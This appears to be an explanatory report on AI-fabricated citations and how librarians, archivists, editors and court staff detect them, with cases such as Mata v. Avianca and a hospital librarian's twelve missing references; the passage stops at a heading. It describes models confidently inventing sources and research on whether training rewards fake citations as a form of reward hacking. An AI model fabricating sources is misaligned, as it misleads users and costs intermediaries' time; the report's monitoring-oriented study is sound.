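# Librarians, court staff, editors and pharmacists as a detection channel for AI errors after deployment

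## What AI fabrications are and who meets them downstream

AI fabrications are content that an AI system invents and presents as fact, such as a book, a journal article, a court case or a drug dosage that has no source. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, write them fluently and format them correctly, and the person who asked often has no reason to doubt the answer. Some fabrications go no further than that person. Others end up in a library loan request, a court filing, a manuscript or a question to a pharmacist, where someone else has to find the cited work or act on the information.

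In 2023, Amy Chatfield, a librarian at the University of Southern California's Norris Medical Library, encountered a list of fabricated sources, as Hicks (2023) reports in *No, ChatGPT Can't Be Your New Research Assistant*. A researcher had asked Chatfield's colleague for 35 sources, and Chatfield could not find any of them, although each came with an author, a journal, a date and page numbers. One was "Loan-out corporations for entertainers and athletes: A closer look", supposedly from the Journal of Legal Tax Research. Chatfield noticed that every title contained the term "loan-out corporation" and that many of the articles were dated 2018 or 2019. Those dates were suspiciously early, because the term became popular through a federal tax law that took effect only in 2018, and academic articles usually take a year or more to appear. The two librarians asked the researcher where the list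 came from and learned that ChatGPT had produced it. By Chatfield's account, it had fooled the researcher, the colleague and, "for a good 10 minutes", Chatfield herself.

Librarians at the cancer centre Memorial Sloan Kettering also report in *ChatGPT and Fake Citations* that, since ChatGPT's launch, they have received more requests for cancer studies that turn out not to exist.

### Why a model produces a reference to nothing

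A language model learns the patterns of a very large body of text. The format of a reference is an easy pattern to learn: surname, initials, year, title, journal, volume and page numbers. But there is no pattern to which article appears on which pages of which volume, so the model can reproduce those details only if they appeared often enough in its training text. Otherwise, it fills them in with something plausible.

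Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turn this into a theorem. They imagine using the model as a sorter, which has to separate valid statements from plausible errors in a half-and-half mix. The rate at which the model generates errors then has a floor:

err ≥ 2 · err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err_sort is the share of statements the model sorts wrongly, |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible wrong ones, and δ measures the model's miscalibration, which is usually small after the first stage of training. A citation has far more wrong versions than right ones, so |V|/|E| is also small, and the floor on the model's error rate is roughly twice its sorting error. For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, if 20% of those in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has finished only that first stage should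 get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The volume and page numbers of an obscure article have about as little pattern as a birthday. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots without web search for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each gave a different wrong title and a wrong year.

That explains why models make errors, but not why they state them confidently. Developers train models further after this first stage, partly to make them more truthful. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still fabricate because of how tests are scored. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only raise the score.

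There is now some experimental evidence on citations in particular. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions to twelve versions of open-weight models (models anyone can download), some from before this later training and some from after it. Fabrication rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. Explicitly asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the later versions but not in the early ones, and the two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. Naboulsi also built an automatic judge that assessed only the surface of the citations, not whether the works existed. It preferred the later versions' output 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more. Naboulsi's answer to whether training rewards fake references is "possibly, but not proven", since simply obeying the request would produce the same numbers, and only an experiment that changes the reward during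 training could settle it.

Asking for sources seems to trigger fabricated citations. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) found no formal citations in 3,030 answers to questions that did not ask for sources. People who need a reading list are therefore the most exposed.

Web search helps systems avoid fabricating references because they can copy a reference from a page they have just retrieved, but only if they run a search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. About 6% of the exchanges involved a search, though the share has been growing. Given the same 1,000 prompts, one OpenAI model ran searches for 140 of them and one Anthropic model for 825.

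AI systems that search the web still generate their answers, so they can still fabricate sources. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses that search-equipped systems, mostly from 2025, gave as sources. Between 3% and 13% were dead links with no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of past web pages, and so had probably never existed. The highest rate came from a "deep research" agent, which runs many searches and writes a long report. Rao and colleagues suspect that such agents blend the addresses of several retrieved pages into a new one. Amani and colleagues applied the same classification to their conversations and found 1–2%. Giving models a closed list of papers to cite does not quite bring the rate to zero. In the experiments of *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*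 (2026), up to 1.2% of the citations from models given such a list were still to something outside it.

### How often current models do it

The figures people tend to remember are from 2023, when 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. The fabrication rate for the models that replaced them is harder to summarize in one number.

Naser asked ten models, most of them small and cheap, for references in four academic fields and checked 69,557 results against three scholarly databases. Under strict matching, the share without a match ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Under looser matching, the range was 9.3%–23.8%. The looser figures are probably a better estimate of how many works were wholly invented, because a follow-up web check of 75 borderline references found that 71 were real. On the strict count, references in structural engineering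 went unmatched about twice as often as those in AI research, which fits the idea that models make more errors on subjects where they have less training text.

Newer AI models have not reliably made fewer citation errors. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT's free default model and looked up more than 8,000 case citations. The GPT-3.5 versions got around 25% wrong. A mid-2024 version of GPT-4o got 1.23% wrong, but GPT-5.1, from late 2025, got 6.57% wrong. The later versions also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, so checking took more work even where the error rate had fallen.

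The problem looks worse in biomedicine. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 published passages and asked models without web search to supply it. Across all 26 models, 55.4% of the answers named a paper that could not be found in any of four indexes. For the five models that first appeared in 2026, the figure was 35.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but it declined to answer about half the time, and 21.3% of the answers it did give were fabrications. The test is hard because in 50 of the 69 passages the missing reference was itself a published fabrication, so a real paper that fits may not exist.

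The best measurement for models from the second half of 2026 comes from Thai law. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) checked every statute section that 33 models cited from memory. Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections without inventing any. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940 and Gemini 4 Argon one of 3,692, while the weakest open-weight model invented 53% of the sections it cited. With a search tool, all 13 proprietary models had fabrication rates at or near zero. This is a real change, but it may not hold for journal articles, because a statute book is a closed, numbered list and a wrong guess within a real law can easily match a section that exists.

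Averaging these figures would not be useful. People using one of the strongest models with search switched on will probably receive an invented source very rarely, while people using a small model on an obscure topic may receive several in one list, and both groups can bring their lists to the same library desk.

### Three ways a reference can be wrong

A reference can cite a source that does not exist, get the details of a real source wrong, or cite a real source correctly for a claim the source does not make.

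AI citations to real papers often contain wrong details. When the models that Topaz and colleagues tested named a real paper with a working identifier, the author list was correct in only 51.7% of cases. The incorrect lists typically had the right first author and invented co-authors. Hicks reports that ChatGPT also mixed real and invented details when The Chronicle of Higher Education asked it for three academic articles on great white sharks. Two of the articles did not exist, and the third had the title of a 1998 book by someone else.

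Misuse of real sources is especially well documented in law. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, cites a public database of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support. Demir also asked models to pick the holding (the point of law a case decided) that fits a passage, with "none of these" among the options. In the 1,670 items where none of the holdings was right, Claude Haiku 5.5 still picked one 81% of the time, GPT-6 Luna 67% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 38%. These are current but inexpensive models, and Demir ran them on low reasoning settings.

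An outsider can detect a nonexistent source far more easily than wrong details or a misused source. It takes only an existence check, a search of catalogues, indexes or databases for the cited work. The checker doesn't need to understand loan-out corporations, see the conversation with the chatbot or have access to the full text. Wrong details are less conspicuous because a search on the title may still succeed. Human authors have also always made slips in dates and names, so a checker can infer little about the cause from a slip. A checker can catch a misused source only by reading it and understanding the claim.

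Automatic checkers have much the same difficulty. Liu and colleagues built one for legal briefs that reliably caught nonexistent cases, but when run on GPT-5, it found only 53% of wrong page references and 83% of misstated holdings. It also raised many false alarms.

A failed search does not prove that a reference doesn't exist. When Naser rechecked 75 references that the databases had failed to match, 8 were real. The line between invented and garbled references is also unclear. Of the references that failed Naser's strict test, 58% were probably real papers that had narrowly missed the threshold, about 36% were near or distant distortions of real titles, and only 6% resembled nothing in the databases. Whether a librarian records "does not exist" or "wrong details" may depend on how long they searched.

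As models improve, errors that an existence check can catch are disappearing faster than other errors. The web addresses in the conversations that Amani and colleagues examined were almost all real, yet 15–20% or more of the claims in the answers were not supported by any page the system had found. A librarian who sees fewer citations to nonexistent articles in 2026 than in 2023 therefore cannot infer much about whether AI answers have become more accurate overall.

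### From the error to a remedy

Chatfield was an intermediary, a professional who receives AI output through a patron, litigant, author or patient and handles it as part of ordinary work. Court staff, journal editors and pharmacists are also intermediaries. They don't catch every error, and an audit of 111 million references is relevant to what editors miss. But they look things up as part of their work, whether or not anyone suspects an AI system.

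That makes them a possible source for post-deployment monitoring, the systematic collection and analysis of evidence about how an AI system behaves once people are using it. This evidence can include both incidents and flaws. An incident is a real event in which an AI system contributed to harm, loss or a breach of policy. *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case in which a New York court sanctioned a lawyer over citations ChatGPT had made up, is clearly an incident. A flaw is any condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows undesirable effects, whether or not harm has followed. Chatfield's 35 sources are clear evidence of a flaw, but they cost only some working time because the librarians caught the problem before anybody cited the articles. A register that accepts only incidents could easily exclude reports from intermediaries who catch errors before they cause serious harm.

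A fabrication leads to a remedy only if it reaches a professional who recognises it. People must then trace it to a particular AI system, report it, count it together with similar reports, and act on the result. Some errors are lost at every step. If half were lost at each of the five steps from reaching a professional to being counted, about 3 in 100 would be counted. The real fractions are unknown, and they surely differ by type of error, with nonexistent sources the most likely to be counted.

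The librarians in Chatfield's case recognised the fabrications and traced them to ChatGPT, a name that by then covered both a free model and GPT-4, which subscribers paid $20 a month to use. But Hicks mentions no report to OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Chatfield held a workshop for faculty on false citations, and two librarians at Duke University, who had seen the same problem, published a blog post advising readers not to ask ChatGPT for sources. Both were sensible steps aimed at users. OpenAI declined the Chronicle's request for an interview.

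## How libraries come across works that do not exist

In December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release, students at the institution where Leo Lo then worked began asking for books and articles that did not exist. Lo, who now heads the University of Virginia's library, found this alarming, according to the university's *Q&A*. Marydee Ojala expected such requests to become rarer as library users learned about the problem, but they have kept coming (*Librarians, We Have a Hallucination Problem*, 2026).

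Librarians come across works that do not exist when readers ask for them. Their routines for finding difficult items predate chatbots. These routines differ between reference desks, interlibrary loan offices and archives, and so does the chance that a failed search leads someone to recognise a fabrication.

### At the reference desk

A patron usually brings a title and an author, or a full citation, and asks where to get the work. Some mention a chatbot straight away, because they assume a trained searcher can find what they couldn't. Others don't, and the librarian starts looking for a real work. AskAway's *How to Handle AI Generated References*, a guide for staff of an online reference service that colleges and universities in British Columbia share, gives an example. A patron wanted the full text of "The African American Dream: A Conceptual Framework" by Nikitah Okembe-RA Imani, from the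 June 2009 issue of the Journal of African American Studies, pages 133–147. The journal and the scholar are real, and the volume and issue numbers are valid, but the paper does not exist.

In September 2025, reference librarian Eddie Kristan described to Claire Woodcock of the technology news site 404 Media how he checks whether a book exists. He looks for the title in his own library's catalogue, then in WorldCat, which combines the catalogues of libraries around the world. If neither lists it, he starts to get suspicious. Libraries seldom catalogue zines, broadcasts and some other works, so a conventional book missing from WorldCat is more suspect than one of those. He may then find the title on a platform like Kindle Direct Publishing, Amazon's self-publishing service, in which case the book exists, though an AI system may have written it.

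Articles take more steps to check. Katie Bishop, a librarian at the University of Nebraska Medical Center, suggests searching for the exact title in quotation marks, checking whether the volume, issue and page numbers fit the journal, and looking for the author's own list of publications. AskAway advises its staff to start with an ordinary search engine and to open the library's systems only once they know the work is real. This saves time, but Ojala notes that fabricated citations turn up in Google Scholar, Google's index of academic literature. Google Scholar creates entries for works that other papers cite, even if it hasn't found them, so an invented article can get an entry as soon as one author cites it. A careful check therefore requires finding the article itself or looking in the journal issue where it supposedly appeared.

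A list of references raises suspicion faster than a single title. Futurism reported one librarian's account of searching for three citations from a student's list and finding none of them. When she asked where the list came from, the student admitted that it was from an AI source. If the student had brought only one of the three citations, the librarian might well have blamed a typing error.

AskAway warns that patrons can get defensive if a librarian asks whether a reference came from ChatGPT, and recommends asking how they found out about the work instead. That question probably helps keep the conversation friendly, but it is less useful for finding out which AI system made the error, since a patron could naturally answer "I found it online."

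The conversation normally ends with the librarian explaining that the work probably doesn't exist and offering to help find real ones, but some patrons don't accept this. Alison Macrina, director of the Library Freedom Project, which trains librarians on technology and its ethics, told 404 Media that librarians describe patrons defending a chatbot's recommendations to them. Gizmodo's *Librarians Are Tired of Being Accused of Hiding Secret Books* reports that some patrons refuse to believe the librarian at all. AskAway's guidance covers how to calm a frustrated patron and redirect the search, but it has no step for recording the fabrication or telling anyone else about it.

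### In the interlibrary loan office

An interlibrary loan office borrows books from other libraries and obtains copies of articles its own library doesn't have. The patron fills in a form, and the staff may never speak to them.

At Saint Francis University in Pennsylvania, software tries to match the citation first, and staff search by hand if that fails. They may cancel the request if the citation has too little information, or if the journal's title doesn't match its ISSN (the eight-digit number that identifies a journal) or the volumes and issues that exist. Janie Rager explained this to patrons in *Why did I receive an email* in 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released. A fabricated article fails in the same ways as a mistyped one, so the procedure stops both but doesn't distinguish between them.

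The patron then gets an email. Rachel Atwood's *Why was my CSU+ request cancelled?* explains that at California State University, Los Angeles, a patron whose citation the library couldn't verify can request the item again with more information. This works well for a garbled citation, but there is no more information to find for an invented one, and a patron who goes back to the chatbot may return with more invented details.

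When staff cancel an interlibrary loan request for a work that does not exist, the reason they select is often the only record of the fabrication. The cancellation reasons that Joyner Library, at East Carolina University, explains to patrons include "Other" and "Too new for interlibrary loan". The library also has a code for fake requests, but it is meant for requests that staff make up to test the software. Staff would probably record an invented article as an unverified citation or under "Other", and nobody could later distinguish it from a real article cited with the wrong year.

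Some interlibrary loan offices now ask patrons to check references before requesting them. On its interlibrary loan page, the University of Essex asks anyone with an AI-generated list to verify that the items exist, because searching for fabricated references can waste significant staff time. If patrons comply, fewer fabrications will reach the office or appear in its records, where others might look for evidence of AI errors. The university also tells patrons not to expect any contact until the library has the item, so librarians have no early opportunity to ask about the source.

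### In an archive

Archives mostly hold things that exist in only one copy, such as letters, registers and case files. Patrons ask for a document by catalogue number or description, and sometimes name the collection or website that is supposed to hold it.

In late 2025, the International Committee of the Red Cross, whose archives are widely used, published an *Important notice* warning that chatbots may invent catalogue numbers, document descriptions and platforms. *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*, Dan Vergano's December 2025 article for Scientific American, gives the Journal of International Relief and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository as examples of invented sources.

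The ICRC directs users to its official online catalogue and to published scholarship that cites its records. If a reference appears in neither, the citation may be incomplete, another institution may hold the document, or a chatbot may have made it up. Telling these apart may require looking into the reference's administrative history, which presumably means how the organisation numbered and moved its files. The ICRC also assures users that a missing record does not mean it is withholding information. An archive of wartime records has more reason to say this than a public library, because some of its users may find concealment plausible.

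The notice is good evidence that ICRC archivists meet the problem often enough to warn the public, but it gives no count of cases and can't show which chatbots are responsible. It names both Gemini and Bard, an older name for the same Google product, so it looks like a list of well-known chatbots rather than of those users said they had used. The ICRC also overstates the problem when it says these tools always produce an answer. Some models decline, as Claude Opus 4.8 often did for Topaz and colleagues.

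The Library of Virginia, which is also the state's archive, gets similar requests by email. Barry Trott of the library wrote in 2026 that the emails often cite historical documents that an AI system has wrongly said are in its collections. Librarians search for these documents at length and don't find them.

### Why a failed search is not proof

Emilia Marcyk, who heads reference services at the Michigan State University Libraries, can't prove definitively that an article doesn't exist. Marcyk can tell the patron where a real article would be and that it isn't there, according to WKAR's *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references*.

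For a journal article, this is strong evidence, because a full citation gives a specific volume and pages that a librarian can check. If another article is on those pages, the citation is wrong, though it may be a garbled citation to a real article.

Publishers sell books to libraries, and libraries catalogue them, so it would be unusual for a conventionally published book to appear in no library catalogue.

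A letter in an archive usually has no second copy for another institution to list. Archivists also tend to describe whole boxes or series of records, because describing every sheet would take far too long, and many have a backlog they haven't described at all. A real letter can therefore easily be missing from the catalogue. Sarah Falls, who runs researcher services at the Library of Virginia, told Vergano that "it is much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist".

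A little probability makes the difference clearer. Let *p* be the chance that a reference is real before anyone looks, and *s* the share of real works that the search would find. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the work is real is:

P(real | not found) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)]

Suppose that a search finds 98% of real journal articles. (The numbers here are illustrative, as nobody has measured them.) If 99% of the references that patrons bring are real, an article that the librarian can't find still has about a 66% chance of existing. If only half are real, that chance falls to about 2%. In an archive where a catalogue search finds only 40% of real documents, and half of the references are real, a document that the search doesn't find still has about a 38% chance of existing.

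Marcyk told WKAR that before ChatGPT, a citation from a patron almost certainly led to something, even if it was hard to get. Now that some requests are for fabricated works, a failed search can mean that the work does not exist. Librarians who get used to fabrications may give up too early on a real but obscure work. Ojala points out that scholars have also long mangled citations, so some untraceable references have nothing to do with AI.

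The quality of a search also depends on how long someone spends on it. Falls told Vergano that the Library of Virginia would ask researchers to vet their sources and disclose any that came from AI, and would probably limit the time its staff spend verifying information. Disclosure could be very useful for tracing errors. The time limit is understandable, but it means librarians will more often stop searching without knowing whether the document exists.

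### Twelve missing articles in a hospital library

A psychologist at the Royal Hallamshire Hospital in England couldn't find two works cited in a paper about mental health care after bowel diversion surgery, and asked Jessica Waite, a librarian there, for help. Retraction Watch, a news site that covers errors and misconduct in research, reported in March 2026 that the two references were recent, and that Waite can usually get recent articles easily. She opened the journal issues where the two works should have been and found different articles.

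Waite looked up every reference in the paper, where many librarians would have only told the psychologist that the references were wrong. Of the 14 references in the paper, which had appeared in the Springer Nature journal Digestive Diseases and Sciences, 12 didn't exist. Waite told Retraction Watch that she could see how one or two might slip through, but "this was a preposterous number."

Waite wrote to Springer Nature, which told her it would investigate. The journal contacted the paper's only author, who told Retraction Watch she had submitted the wrong draft by accident. She said she had used various tools while writing, including AI, and that invented sources appeared each time she refined the draft. She deleted some and kept others to verify later, in case they were real but hard to find. She sent Retraction Watch a new list of 21 sources, but its reporters could verify only four.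 When they asked about this, she sent another list of 25 sources, all of which appeared to be real. She said the article's claims remained unchanged. Springer Nature was still investigating when the story came out.

The author, the reviewers and the editors had all let the references through, and a reader caught them by trying to obtain two. This kind of check works much better on a paper with many invented references than on a paper with only one. If 12 of 14 references are invented, a reader who picks two at random has a 90 in 91 chance of picking at least one invented reference. If only one is invented, the chance is 1 in 7. Real readers do somewhat better than this because they ask librarians for references they have already failed to find. For the same reason, invented works will make up a larger share of requests to librarians than of references in general.

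As far as Retraction Watch's report shows, Waite's psychologist hadn't used a chatbot. If Waite had asked how the psychologist found the articles, as AskAway advises, the truthful answer would have been a peer-reviewed journal. Only the author could have identified the AI tool, which the report doesn't name. The report follows the error to the publisher, the author and the psychologist, but nobody in it contacts the developer of whatever system invented the references.

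Waite could write to a publisher, but a librarian who finds fake references in a patron's private reading list has no publisher to contact. Retraction Watch notes that many other people have contacted it about fake references in published papers. A reader who commented on the story as a fellow librarian had also reported such articles to their publishers.

### A summer reading list full of invented books

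In 2025, special sections of the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer carried the same summer reading list. According to Gizmodo, ten of the 15 books did not exist, although the list credited them to real authors. The freelancer who compiled the list told 404 Media that he had used AI and hadn't checked the results before the list was syndicated.

People then went to their libraries for the books. Kristan had been getting requests for nonexistent books since late 2022, but he told 404 Media that the problem got worse that summer, when patrons began asking him for the same invented titles.

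Each title was easy to check, because a living novelist's books are well documented and a new one that appears in neither WorldCat nor the publisher's catalogue is almost certainly not real. The requests were also unusual because they were repeated. A chatbot's answer to one student normally produces a request at one library, and the next student gets a different answer. Here, one unchecked answer reached the readers of two large newspapers. If libraries had pooled their failed searches, the same titles would have turned up in several places at once, and someone could have traced them to the newspapers within days. However, a hundred requests for one of these books would be evidence of only one AI error that reached many readers.

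The patrons got the titles from a newspaper, so they couldn't have told a librarian that AI was involved. Its involvement is public only because a journalist asked the freelancer. According to Kristan, the librarian explains the matter to each patron who asks. 404 Media doesn't mention any library reporting the problem to the newspapers or to an AI developer, and doesn't name the system the freelancer used. Readers who noted down a title but never looked for it may still believe the book exists.

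### How often libraries see it

The most frequently quoted figure comes from the Library of Virginia. Falls told Vergano that the library estimates that ChatGPT generated 15% of the reference questions it receives by email, and that some of these questions include fabricated citations. The 15% covers all questions written by ChatGPT, whether or not they contain a fabricated citation. The share of emailed questions that do contain one could be lower, or it could be higher, because patrons may also include a chatbot's citation in an email they write themselves.

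It is also unclear how the library arrived at the 15%. Trott writes in a post for the Library of Virginia that the questions "appear" to come from people using AI tools, which suggests that staff judge by the style of the email. Trott adds that the number is increasing but gives no figure. Futurism left out the qualifier "some" when it reported that the 15% of questions "include hallucinated primary source documents and published works".

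Other libraries describe a change without giving figures. In *Check Your Sources*, a 2024 blog for health researchers, Emory University librarians said they had noticed more requests for articles that don't exist. Marcyk told WKAR, in an account that later entered the AI Incident Database, that invented references have become harder to spot and that more patrons now arrive with an answer they want to verify. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, a medical library study from October 2026, lists the time that staff and users lose on nonexistent articles among its concerns but does not measure it. These accounts are fairly good evidence that the problem is real and widespread, because they agree and come from people with direct experience in different kinds of libraries. They are weak evidence of a trend, since librarians who have read about fabrications are also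 more likely to recognise them.

The largest survey, by the Library Freedom Project, collected 555 responses from library workers over three weeks in September and October 2025. Tess Wilson (2026) presented preliminary findings in *Using Stories from the Library Community to Build AI Policy*. Respondents chose from a list of possible concerns about AI, and 85.9% selected inaccuracy and hallucinations. Some, answering open questions about how AI affects their work and their patrons, mentioned patrons looking for AI citations or books, and "hallucinated materials". Wilson doesn't report how many gave these answers, or how many such requests they had received.

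The respondents are also unlikely to be typical. The invitation, which Craig Guild (2025, *LFP*) passed on to an online group for academic librarians, described the survey as reflecting the organisation's sceptical approach and focusing mostly on potential harms. Anyone with the link could answer, and librarians who had recently spent hours looking for a nonexistent article had more reason to do so. The responses can show what kinds of trouble librarians run into, but the percentages don't apply to library workers in general. The Library of Virginia's own survey, of 331 public library staff in August 2025, covered their use of AI and their feelings about it.

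In *When AI Answers First, What Happens to Reference Work?*, Martian Jinio and Lastimosa (2026) studied a much smaller sample more closely. They started discussion threads on Reddit in April 2026 and analysed 19 comments from people who worked in academic, public, science and archival settings. They sorted the comments into four themes: checking and repairing AI output, adapting routines to AI, questions of trust and authority, and librarians' own selective use of AI. They concluded, in work presented at the August 2026 congress of IFLA, the international federation of library associations, that AI is shifting librarians' labour towards verification and correction rather than replacing them.

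Nineteen comments can't support such a general conclusion. The commenters chose to reply to a thread about AI in libraries, and the study can't compare the hours they spend on verification now with the hours they spent before. The study is more useful as a description of the work. Checking and repair were a separate theme across several kinds of library, which fits the accounts from Virginia and Michigan.

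Two surveys from autumn 2025 addressed more directly how common requests for nonexistent articles are. *Call for Participation* (Laird, Marrese and Williams, 2025) invited academic library staff to report their experiences with such requests, with one questionnaire for interlibrary loan staff and another for reference librarians. The surveys closed on 17 September 2025, but searches up to December 2026 found no published results. Any results will probably rest on what staff remember, and people remember strange requests better than ordinary ones.

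The same searches found no library that has published a count of requests for works that don't exist. They may have missed one, and some library may well keep a tally for its own use. An interlibrary loan office could start a tally more easily than a reference desk, because its software already logs every request and the reason for any cancellation. Staff would need a separate cancellation reason for works they believe are invented, and enough time to search thoroughly before using it.

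## How courts find and record invented authorities

A lawyer who files a brief also has to send it to the other side, which gains if it can show that a cited case doesn't exist. No one has a similar incentive to check a library patron's reading list. If the opposing lawyer or the judge's staff find a fabrication, the judge may describe it in a public written order. These orders are the main reason AI fabrications are much better documented in law than in libraries.

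### A fabricated case from filing to order

*Mata v. Avianca* was a personal injury claim against an airline. When the airline asked a federal court in Manhattan to dismiss it, the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT to research their reply because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal decisions. The reply cited at least six decisions that did not exist, according to Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about AI fabrications. One was "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines".

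The airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases. The claimant's lawyers defended them and submitted purported copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated. On 22 June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly for the original error and partly for defending it. He also required them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion, but did not require them to write to OpenAI.

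Most later cases follow similar steps. The opponent looks up a citation, can't find the case and tells the court, or the judge's staff find the problem themselves. The judge then issues an order to show cause, which requires the filer to explain why the court should not punish them, and decides on a sanction. In the decisions that Charlotin lists for two weeks of January 2026, the most common outcome was a warning. One lawyer had to pay $7,000 in costs. Another had to swear, with every later filing in that court, that they had personally checked all the citations.

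*After the Hallucination* (Feldman, 2026) reviewed 100 recently resolved US cases involving lawyers and found that those who promptly admitted the error faced serious consequences much less often. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a foreclosure appeal in which opposing counsel found six nonexistent cases in the opening brief. Instead of admitting the error, the lawyer who filed the brief blamed citation or formatting problems and kept citing nonexistent cases, for a total of 23 fake citations.

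The judge may also send the order to others. In an Alabama case, the lawyer responsible had to pay more than $55,000 towards the opponent's fees. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports that the court told its clerk to send the order to the state bar and the chief judges of Alabama's three federal districts. Those recipients can discipline a lawyer but can't do anything about the AI system.

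### What each office in a courthouse can notice

The clerk's office receives and records filings and checks formalities such as signatures and fees. Its staff don't normally read the legal argument, so nothing alerts them to an invented case if the citation is correctly formatted. Federal rules also forbid them to refuse a paper solely because its form is wrong. They can more easily notice when a litigant suddenly files far more documents than before. The UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession's *GenAI, Fake Law & Fallout* (2025), a review of 520 cases from ten countries, lists such "flooding" as one of four recurring problems with AI in litigation.

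Law clerks have a different job despite the similar name. They work for a judge, usually early in their careers, and they research the parties' arguments and help draft decisions. They routinely look up cited cases as part of this work.

Checking whether a cited case exists is quick because a US citation gives either a volume and page in a series of published decisions or a number in a commercial database. Liu and colleagues describe a lawyer who cited "Tinch v. Video Industrial Services" with a number from one such database, Westlaw. The number belongs to an unrelated case, *Dolberry v. Jakob*, so anyone who looked it up would have seen the error. Another lawyer cited a real Pennsylvania decision, *Blackwell v. Eskin*, for a point about defamation that it doesn't contain. A law clerk would have to read the decision to notice that.

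Errors that can be found only by reading the cited case may be growing more common. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations and false statements of law attributed to real cases (Calvert 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*).

Judge Marina Garcia Marmolejo of the Southern District of Texas wrote in July 2025 that one of the country's busiest dockets left few resources for finding AI citations. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), she sanctioned a lawyer whose brief cited only one real case, which the opposing side had supplied.

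People who represent themselves are less able to check authorities. In Canada, a tribunal could reasonably tell a litigant that checking takes "a simple search on CanLII", a free database of the country's judgments. The United States has no single free equivalent. The federal courts' system, PACER, charges by the page, and Liu and colleagues report that commercial providers routinely bill up to $100 per query.

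### Who finds the fabrication first

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often opponents find a fabrication before the court does. Bloomberg Government reports that opposing counsel often point out fabrications and that judges sometimes discover them, but gives no figures. Charlotin's database has no field for who found the fabrication first. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn analysed 114 of the database's US cases in which lawyers were responsible, but didn't separate errors identified by opposing counsel, by the court or by both.

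Either opposing lawyers or judges may find invented cases. The New Zealand Law Society's *Case Law AI* reports that in *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey*, the leading English case, a junior barrister cited five nonexistent cases and the opposing housing authority's solicitor raised the problem. In *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche* (2026), the judges of the federal appeals court in Chicago found the problem themselves. About half of the cases cited in the brief either did not exist or were falsely labeled as that court's own decisions.

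A researcher could roughly estimate how often courts, rather than opponents, find fabrications by reading a random sample of orders and noting who raised the problem, but this would probably overstate the courts' share. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an opponent who wants sanctions must first serve the motion on the filer and wait 21 days. If the filer withdraws the brief in that time, the motion never reaches the judge and there is no order to count. A judge who finds a fabrication doesn't have to wait. But when both sides represent themselves, the court may be the only one able to check.

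### Do opponents have to check each other's citations?

US lawyers must report serious misconduct by other lawyers if they know of it, but they have no general duty to investigate an opponent's filings, according to UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*. Several courts have recently suggested that they expect more of lawyers.

In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), the California Court of Appeal fined a lawyer $10,000 for two briefs with fake citations. Xira reports that the court refused to award the other side its fees because opposing counsel had not reported or even detected the fakes. In *Landberg v. City of New York* (2026), New York appeal judges preparing for a hearing found at least three apparently fictitious cases in the brief of a woman who had tripped on a pavement. They asked the landowner's lawyer why nobody had raised the problem, and one judge said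 that opposing lawyers also have a responsibility to alert the court. They then asked the city's lawyer, who said she had concentrated on the part of the brief that concerned the city.

In *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street*, Barago (2026) argues that lawyers can no longer assume that an authority in an opponent's brief exists. Lawyers who find fake citations sometimes receive money for it. In Illinois, a law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that discovered their fake citations.

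Routinely checking an opponent's citations costs clients money. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, notes that software can check citations in bulk, but a lawyer still has to examine each apparent error, confirm that it isn't a typo and write up the analysis. A lawyer who complains about a typo also risks looking petty. Nonetheless, the post concludes that quite a few judges get annoyed when opponents fail to warn them about invented citations.

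These courts have refused fees or admonished opposing lawyers, which falls short of an enforceable duty to check every citation. Fee awards probably encourage more checking than admonishments do, because they pay for the time spent checking. But they work only against someone who can pay, and most people who cite fabricated cases have no lawyer and may have little money.

### Charlotin's database

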